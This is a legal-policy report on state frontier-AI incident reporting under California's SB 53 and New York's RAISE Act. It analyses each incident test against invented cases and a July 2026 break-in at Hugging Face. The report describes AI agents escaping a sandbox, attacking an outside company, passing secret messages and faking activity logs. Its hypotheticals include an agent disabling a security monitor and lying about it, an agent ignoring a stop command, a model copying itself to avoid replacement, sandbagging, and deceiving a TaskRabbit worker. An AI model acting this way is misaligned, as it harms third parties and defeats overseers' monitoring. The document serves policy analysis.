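# Reporting frontier AI safety incidents to state agencies in California and New York

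## Two state laws and the offices that receive reports

California and New York have each enacted a law that requires the companies building the largest artificial intelligence models to report certain dangerous events to a state office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". Roughly, the term covers injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or a model escapes control, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

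In California, the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. In New York, they will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Both laws also require the biggest developers to publish their safety procedures and to send the same offices confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

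### Which companies the laws cover

The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, match almost word for word. Both define a "foundation model" as a general-purpose AI model that learns from a broad data set and that people can adapt to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Running without pause, 100,000 processors that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about twelve days to reach that total.

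A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to. A company enters the category when it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. If a laboratory belongs to a bigger group, its parent's revenue counts towards the total. A start-up that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes "large" only in 2027.

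Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the California bill applied to models above the computing threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Their letter is reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September. The objection fairly describes the duty to publish a safety framework, but not the duty to report incidents. However, in both states the fines for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers.

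SB 53 does not require California to publish a list of the companies it covers, so outsiders have to infer which ones they are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the clearest case, because its letter supporting the bill, which the committee also reproduced, described SB 53 as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The same letter named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as other frontier laboratories with similar safety policies. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave his own examples at the September hearing, where he contrasted start-ups with "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

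Two well-placed sources, Anthropic and the bill's author, Wiener, therefore support counting Google and OpenAI. Only Wiener's statement supports counting Meta. The evidence for Microsoft is weaker because it comes from a competitor's remark about safety policies, not from a statement about how much computing a Microsoft model used. Neither Wiener nor Anthropic mentioned xAI, the maker of Grok, which observers would usually put in the same group. None of these statements is a finding by a state agency. Outsiders can establish revenue fairly easily, but only the developer knows first-hand how many operations went into a training run. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring the California Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could verify the definitions when it recommends updates to them, which it must do every year starting by 1 January 2027.

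New York will have something closer to an official list, because the new office must publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement. They must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that are at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 has no equivalent clause on territory. Wiener told the committee that doing business in California triggers the law, and that as far as he knew all the relevant companies do business there.

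### How California settled on Cal OES

SB 53 is Wiener's second attempt at such a law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and would have gone much further. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance. The bill would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

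Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

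One of the Report's proposals was adverse-event reporting, in which the people closest to a failure send an account of it to a central body that can look for patterns. Medicine and aviation have long used the practice. In passages quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the working group argued that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what risks they carry, and that policy suffers if that knowledge stays inside the company. Its example was the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. Reporting is a way to share some of that knowledge outside the company once models are in use. The working group favoured a hybrid of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from downstream users, because it thought the combination would add most to the evidence base. The proposal answered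 the veto fairly directly, since the governor had wanted evidence before rules and reporting was a way to collect it.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and allows any member of the public to do so. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

The law followed the Report less closely on whom to cover. The working group cautioned against thresholds based on developer size because small companies can build influential and risky models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The trade groups quoted this passage against the bill. Wiener responded that he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on the largest companies. The two-tier structure is a compromise between these positions. It is reasonable for incident reporting because the duty to report does not depend on a developer's size.

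The July 2025 draft would have sent the reports to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis under the same title. The Attorney General would also have reviewed the reports, sued violators and rewritten the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Late amendments, dated 5 September 2025, made Cal OES the recipient instead, according to a Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature. They also removed the Attorney General's power to make regulations, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

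Neither the committee's September analysis nor anyone at the September hearing explained why Cal OES was chosen to receive the incident reports. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, testified that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also includes Encode's account that the governor's office helped shape them. At the hearing, Wiener mentioned Cal OES only when he described the in-house risk summaries, which companies would now send there confidentially instead of publishing. He did not mention that the incident reports would also go to a different office than before, and no legislator asked about the change.

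The possible explanations are all guesses. Cost may have played a part. An earlier fiscal analysis from the California Legislature estimated that setting up the reporting system, reviewing incidents and other related work would probably cost the Attorney General's department in the low millions of dollars a year. But any agency that received the reports would have to do that work. Another possible reason is that companies may write more candidly to an office that cannot sue them.

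In its September analysis, the committee defended a separate rule requiring developers to warn law enforcement or another suitable authority of imminent danger to life, arguing that such authorities could respond swiftly in ways Cal OES might not be able to. This suggests that Cal OES is mainly a place to collect and study reports, and that it was probably not chosen for its ability to respond to AI emergencies.

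The committee approved the amended bill by 12 votes to 1. Cal OES (2025) lists SB 53 with the year's other legislation affecting the office, including bills on wildfire mitigation, fire-safe building standards and price gouging during emergencies.

### New York's two versions

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the New York bill. The version passed in June differed a good deal from the law about to take effect. It covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It had no revenue test. The unsigned online explainer *Guide to the RAISE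 Act* lists the state Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as the two recipients of incident reports.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and recorded an agreement on amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's. The amending bill, S8828, was introduced on 8 January 2026 and became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), an alert published the following week, called it the final version.

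S8828 repealed and replaced the entire 2025 article. It adopted California's definitions and $500 million revenue threshold, dropped the $100 million computing-cost test, and moved the start date from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027.

Many summaries still describe the repealed text, and the $100 million figure usually identifies them. Criticism of the act also needs to be checked against the 2026 version. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects to the Attorney General's discretion to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk", but that phrase does not appear in the 2026 version's operative provisions.

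New York's alignment with California did not extend to the choice of agency. New York dropped its emergency services division as a recipient of reports months after California added its own emergency office. The legislative findings may reflect a difference in purpose. California's legislature declared that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislature copied most of that sentence but shortened the phrase to "monitor effectively".

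### Who does what

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Who has the fuller duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | The new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) |
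| Who enforces the duty to report | Attorney General, by civil suit | Attorney General, by civil suit |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Cal OES runs the reporting channel, reviews what developers file, holds the confidential risk summaries and, starting in 2027, writes an anonymized annual summary of incidents. It may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Under SB 53, it can make regulations only to recognize federal reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own.

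The Attorney General enforces SB 53, although some summaries say Cal OES does. Civil penalties under the law require an action "brought only by the Attorney General". SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain safety concerns or violations to the Attorney General, who must publish an anonymized annual report on those disclosures.

The DFS office has the same core tasks and several more. It collects the disclosure statements, charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the system, and can write rules to implement the act, including rules for requesting further information after an incident. After a hearing, it can also fine a developer that files no disclosure statement, files a false one or fails to pay its share of the costs. For an unreported incident, however, New York's Attorney General has the power to seek a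 penalty, as the Attorney General does in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the department's enforcement authority as broad is therefore an overstatement.

In both states, the office that reads the reports is separate from the official who can sue over a missing one. The RAISE Act partly addresses this separation by requiring the DFS office to consider forwarding incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General. SB 53 lets Cal OES decide whether to forward incident reports to "appropriate state agencies."

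## What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 has four alternative tests for a critical safety incident, and a developer must report any event that meets one of them. In the text that the California Legislature enacted, they cover:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights test);
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes (the catastrophic-harm test);
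- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury (the loss-of-control test);
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk (the deception test).

Only the deception test can apply before any harm has occurred. The final amendments narrowed some categories in earlier drafts "to those that actually result in harm", according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

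### Access to model weights

Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a full copy can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor it. The weights test covers outsiders who break in and insiders who exceed their permissions, whether they view, alter or copy the weights. It is met only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.

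The July 2025 draft had no such condition, according to the earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under that draft, theft alone or any unauthorized access would have been reportable.

The injury condition can be hard to apply because it depends on causation. Suppose thieves use a copied model to plan an attack on a hospital's network, and a patient dies in an ambulance diverted to another hospital. SB 53 gives no guidance on whether the theft "results in" that death. The developer may also have no way of knowing that the attackers used its model.

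SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second definition of "critical safety incident". This definition covers all foundation models, and its test for incidents involving model weights includes damage to property. It helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, but it does not widen what a developer must report to Cal OES.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-harm test depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a very large scale. The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or losses. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

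- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons route covers deliberate misuse by people, however closely they direct the model, but the route for cyberattacks and crimes excludes misuse that people closely direct. If a criminal gang directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside that second route even if hundreds of people die. The July draft, which covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, would have included it. The July draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final text counts only harm from a single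 incident. But the final text lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A pathogen protocol that is also in a textbook is therefore excluded, but one that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot is not. Risks from lawful federal government activity are excluded too. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, notes that late amendments added both exclusions. Harm from a model combined with other software is also excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it.

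The act also does not count a loss in the value of equity as property damage. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and lowers the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts towards the threshold. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen funds and probably stolen data can count, although the data's value would be open to dispute.

It is less clear whether the harm itself must pass the threshold. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and an attacker releases the agent in a crowded station but injures only twelve people because the device partly fails. On a narrow reading, the risk was of more than 50 casualties, so it never materialized. On a wider reading, there was a foreseeable risk of mass casualties, the attack happened, and harm resulted. The test refers only to "harm" and does not repeat the numbers.

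The narrow reading seems more natural, and it fits the committee's July analysis, which described the threshold as high and as capturing only "the most dire situations". But a clause near the end of SB 53 supports the wider reading by requiring courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes.

In its September analysis, the committee gave a developer's "detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident, but this example fits neither reading. If nobody has yet used the weapon, there is no harm, and the discovery meets none of the four tests unless the model also deceived its developer. The separate duty to warn the authorities of imminent danger does not cover the discovery either, because it applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses the danger. The committee apparently expected the law to cover this case, but the wording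 does not.

### Loss of control

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The term might mean that the developer can no longer stop or correct a model, or that a model did something harmful that nobody asked it to do, even if one command would have stopped it. The act also does not specify whose control matters. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions the control of the "developer or user", but the loss-of-control test mentions neither.

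The September analysis supports a broad meaning of "loss of control", which it describes as models operating "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". One of its examples is a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and colliding with other boats, because this scored more points than winning. People could still switch that system off. If this counts as loss of control, the phrase covers many ordinary malfunctions, perhaps even a chatbot giving a user dangerous medical advice. A court would not have to follow the committee's usage, and a developer would argue that the phrase must mean more than a mistake.

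The required injury is much less severe than in the catastrophic-harm test. Injury to one person is enough, and it need not be serious. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury," but this one mentions only "bodily injury," which suggests that a minor burn would count. Property damage does not count, although the July draft included it. Under that draft, a runaway agent that wrecked a company's records would have been reportable.

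### Deception of the developer

The deception test has the most conditions. The model must use "deceptive techniques", another undefined term, and must use them against its developer. In its discussion of loss of control, the committee cited an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it was a person with impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. That deception would not meet the test, because it was aimed at the worker and not at OpenAI's controls. Deception is also hard to establish, because a false statement may be a simple error. The wording does not clearly require the deception to succeed, so an attempt that the developer's monitoring catches could still qualify.

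The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Researchers often give a model a reason to deceive to see whether it will. The committee described an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for the new version. Without the exclusion, developers would have to report to the state whenever a model deceived in such an experiment, which would give them a reason to run fewer experiments.

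The exclusion depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A coding test is an evaluation, but it is not designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion probably does not apply if a model tampers with the monitoring during one. A developer might respond that its coding tests are also meant to reveal cheating, and the outcome could then depend on how it had described the tests in advance.

The final condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not specify the baseline for that increase, which could be the developer's last risk assessment, the risk from the previous model, or the risk as it would have looked if the deception had never come to light. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which might serve as a benchmark. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework.

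The July draft did not have this condition, so deception of the developer outside a suitable evaluation was reportable in itself. Under the final text, the developer has to assess how much the event changed the risk of a catastrophe to know whether it must report the event, and two careful companies could reach different answers.

### Five invented events

A hacker's theft of a frontier model's complete weights does not meet the weights test if nobody is injured. It also does not meet the catastrophic-harm test, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because a person, not a model, committed the theft. The case would be closer if the intruder were an unsupervised AI agent built on a frontier model, because the agent would have carried out a cyberattack and arguably stolen very valuable intangible property. The developer could reply that it still has its weights and has lost only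 some of its market value, which is equity. If someone later uses the stolen copy to injure a person, the theft may become reportable.

In the second event, an AI agent is running robotic equipment in a laboratory. It keeps going after a technician sends a stop command, and a moving arm breaks her wrist. This meets the loss-of-control test on almost any reading. The injury would be harder to classify if the agent had misread a sensor and nobody had tried to stop it. The laboratory's lawyer might call that an ordinary industrial accident, while a lawyer for the state could quote the committee's phrase about the absence of "direct control".

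In another hypothetical case, an agent with access to a company's payment system transfers $200 million, without human supervision, to accounts it opened. The definition of catastrophic risk covers this kind of conduct, but the loss is $800 million short of the $1 billion threshold. Six similar thefts would total $1.2 billion, but the Attorney General would have to argue that they were a single incident. The loss-of-control test is not met because nobody was injured. The deception test could apply if the agent falsified records to get past the developer's own monitoring, but hiding the transfers from the company that lost the money would not be enough.

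In the fourth event, an engineer at a frontier developer asks a coding agent to speed up some slow software tests. The agent switches off a security monitor that was slowing them down, then writes in the log that the monitor is still running. The agent appears to have deceived the developer to subvert its monitoring, and it did so during ordinary work rather than an evaluation. The disagreement would be over risk. The company might argue that the agent took a shortcut on a trivial task and that nothing about it suggests mass casualties. A sceptical lawyer could answer that the company's safety case relies on its monitors, so a model that disables one and lies about it shows that the safety case is weaker than the company believed. Both arguments are reasonable, and the company is the first to decide whether the event counts as a critical safety incident.

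Finally, a developer evaluates an unreleased model's knowledge of biology. A filter that should block dangerous answers fails, and the model gives a tester a complete, workable method for making a pathogen. The tester reports the failure, and nobody makes the pathogen. This may be the most alarming of the five events, but it meets none of the tests because there was no harm and no deception. If the model had deliberately performed badly to hide its ability, the event might meet the deception test. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception would probably not apply, because this one was designed to measure biological knowledge.

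### New York's final and 2025 definitions

The RAISE Act would produce the same results in all five cases. The text published by the New York State Senate repeats California's four tests, three routes to catastrophe and exclusions, with only trivial differences in form. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, and legislators then bargained for additions. They did not strengthen the definition of an incident.

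New York's act has no equivalent of California's instruction to construe the law liberally, so courts in the two states could interpret the same words differently. New York also has more ways to revisit the definition. The DFS office must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual report, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It is debatable whether the office could use that power to require reports of near misses. Cal OES has no comparable power, and the California Department of Technology's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not of incidents.

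New York's 2025 version took a different approach. According to the copy of the bill in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a "safety incident" was either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four kinds were:

- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user had requested;
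- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of the model's weights;
- critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Hunton's summary gives the same list. An earlier print of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, had no separate category for known cases of critical harm, so even a disaster would have been reportable only if it fit one of the four kinds of event.

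Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed certain crimes with no meaningful human intervention. The final definition of catastrophe is wider in some ways, because it lowers the casualty threshold and adds a model's evasion of control as another possible cause. The big reduction was in the range of events that a developer must report even if no catastrophe has happened.

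A Reason Foundation article described the 2025 duty as covering anything that could cause an increased risk of critical harm. The duty was narrower, because the event had to fit one of the four kinds and the evidence had to be demonstrable. The article also gave the casualty threshold as 100 million people instead of 100.

The table applies the final definition and two of its predecessors to the five invented events.

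| Event | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | California's July 2025 draft | New York's 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | No | Yes | Yes, if the theft showed increased risk of critical harm |
| One broken wrist | Yes, if this was loss of control | Yes, if this was loss of control | Only if it showed increased risk of critical harm |
| $200 million autonomous theft | No, unless the agent also deceived the developer | Yes, if this was loss of control | Probably |
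| Deception in internal use | Only if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Only if it showed increased risk of critical harm |
| Dangerous answer in a biology test | No | No | Possibly, as a critical failure of a control |

The broken wrist is an exception to the general narrowing of the definition. New York's 2025 version would have required the developer to report it only if it indicated a danger to many more people, while the final definition covers it regardless.

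### The argument over near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Companies and their trade groups understandably prefer a law that excludes most near misses. Whether an event raised the risk of a catastrophe is a matter of opinion, unlike whether someone was injured, and a large frontier developer that gets it wrong could face a civil penalty.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a related argument about SB 53's whistleblower provisions. In a letter reproduced in a floor analysis of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's work on the bill, they asked for a "brightline threshold" and warned that researchers may disagree about which actions constitute a risk. The same reasoning applies to incident reports, and it counts against the enacted law's deception test, which depends on this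 kind of judgment.

The number of reports is another concern. AI agents often do small things that nobody asked for, and New York's 2025 version would have required developers to consider whether each one was evidence of greater danger. Cautious lawyers would tend to report when in doubt, so the receiving office would have to find the few important reports among many trivial ones. According to an estimate in the floor analysis, Cal OES's work under SB 53 might already cost the state in the low millions of dollars a year, depending largely on staffing. Near-miss reports would also contain sensitive details about safeguards that failed. The trade groups worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the internal-use risk summaries, and those same actors would find a large collection of near-miss reports at least as attractive.

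One argument for near-miss reporting is that it fits the law's purpose, which the committee's September analysis described as identifying potential harms and mitigating them "before escalating into catastrophes". AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety, similarly argued that governments need alerts so they can intervene before incidents become catastrophic. A report that arrives only after a catastrophe is too late to allow that. Also, if qualifying events are very rare, the receiving office will have few cases to learn from.

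According to the International AI Safety Report, quoted in both of the committee's analyses, acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Near misses are one of the few ways to get more evidence without waiting for deaths to occur.

Defenders of the final text can fairly say that it provides some early warning of physical accidents. A single injury, which is far below the scale of a catastrophe, can meet the weights and loss-of-control tests, so regulators could learn of a problem while it is still small. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks and financial crime, where an agent could do hundreds of millions of dollars of damage without injuring anyone.

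The arguments for a high threshold are strongest against a category as broad as unrequested behaviour, which could produce many reports of little value. They are much weaker against reporting the theft of a model's weights. Such thefts should be rare, and a developer can more easily establish that someone copied the weights than trace a later injury to the copy. A duty to report theft would therefore be clearer than the present weights test. It would also produce earlier reports, which matters because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy and the state would want to know before anyone used it.

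## Whether the 2026 AI break-ins had to be reported

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack inside a closed environment, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. Three weeks later, a senior Cal OES official said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. He was right about three of the law's four tests. The deception test is less clear, mainly because of evidence that came out after he spoke.

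### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

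The agents took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours as they looked for the answers to the test that OpenAI had set them. In late August, two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the agents' behavior. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported their finding that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. There were no reports of injuries. When KQED published its account in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

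Most of what the public knows comes from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI chose to let in. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked.

### The tests that require injury or catastrophic harm

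The attack does not meet the weights test. The agents were looking for test answers, and the published accounts do not describe anyone taking a frontier model's weights. The weights test also requires a death or bodily injury.

The catastrophic-harm test comes closer to being met. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and arguably evaded their developer's control, both of which the act lists. But the damage was far below the act's thresholds. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal commentary on the attack, described limited monetary harm and no physical injury.

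The wider reading of this legal test, in which smaller harm can be enough, would not help the Attorney General much. He would still have to show that OpenAI's hacking test carried a foreseeable and material risk of, say, a billion-dollar loss in one incident, and then persuade a court that the break-in at Hugging Face was that risk coming true.

The attack falls short of the loss-of-control test only because it injured no one. The agents left the environment OpenAI had confined them to and attacked an outside company without instructions, which is loss of control on most readings of the phrase. If the attack had caused even one minor injury, OpenAI would very likely have had to report it.

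Arnold and Llerena also concluded that these three tests did not apply. They noted that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident the same way, so those laws would not have clearly covered the attack either.

### The deception test

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. That might count as deceiving their developer, or the agents might simply have used every available means to complete a task.

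METR's findings make deception much more likely. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A false log is a clearer case of deception than an escape, because developers rely on logs to see what their agents have done. The act requires that the deception be a way to "subvert" the developer's monitoring, and OpenAI could still argue that the agents were pursuing a better score and that the false entries did not meet this requirement. The strength of that argument depends on what the entries concealed. The test covers only deception of the developer, so the agents' use of stolen credentials against Hugging Face is irrelevant to it.

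SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception test, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and so did Mission Local when it described the reporting duty as covering events outside an evaluation.

OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, using a benchmark called ExploitGym and switching off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's best argument would be that a test of breaking through defences naturally leads models to try the developer's own defences. But it had put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them away from outside systems. Arnold and Llerena knew of nothing to suggest that OpenAI had contemplated an attack on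 a real company, and they considered this condition arguably met. The case that it was met is stronger for the faked logs, because faking logs has little to do with measuring how well a model can hack.

The last condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but that most other improvements in AI models do too. They considered the attack far less severe than the mass injuries or property damage the act describes. OpenAI's account gives their view some support. The company said its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

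A reasonable argument on the other side is that the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and attacked a company that had no part in the test. Their narrow goal is not very reassuring, because similar behaviour could do far more damage if the answers were on a hospital's network. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, told KQED that people would probably call the same intrusion "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had done it. Espionage is not a catastrophe as the act defines it, but his comparison suggests that the low financial cost understates how serious the attack was.

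The legislature's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also support this side. They describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A court that must construe the act liberally could therefore treat the discovery of a dangerous new capability as evidence of increased risk, even if the discovery did little harm.

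Based on the evidence now public, the attack probably involved deceiving the developer, and the exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. It is unclear whether the risk condition was met. OpenAI could have decided in good faith in July that it had nothing to report, but that decision would be harder to defend once it knew about the faked logs.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or increased the risk to the public, without more information. SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on information that reporting is supposed to produce.

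### What California officials said

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of Cal OES, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs.

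A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not settle whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable. That attack was unusual because the AI company's own models were the attackers. Neither quoted statement identifies which part of the deception test the attack failed to meet, so other developers cannot learn much from them about how Cal OES would treat the next case. Such informal statements also would not bind the Attorney General, who enforces the reporting duty and has since sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

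Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. He told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He also said that people who had dismissed such risks as science fiction had been wrong. Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

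The July 2025 draft of California's current law did not require that deception demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk, so the faked logs might have been reportable on their own. The 2025 version of New York's law covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls. Both descriptions fit the Hugging Face attack. But that version also required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so there would still have been an argument about whether the attack showed such a risk.

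### Whether OpenAI told Cal OES anyway

A developer can voluntarily tell the state about an event it has no duty to report, but neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions OpenAI doing so. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That description could include Cal OES but does not name it. Snow's testimony does not establish whether OpenAI told the state, because he could have based his view entirely on the company's public announcement.

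If OpenAI had a duty to report what it knew on 21 July, the 15-day deadline would have passed by 5 August, before the hearing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When a company files no report, outsiders cannot tell whether it had nothing to report or ignored the law.

### The other break-ins

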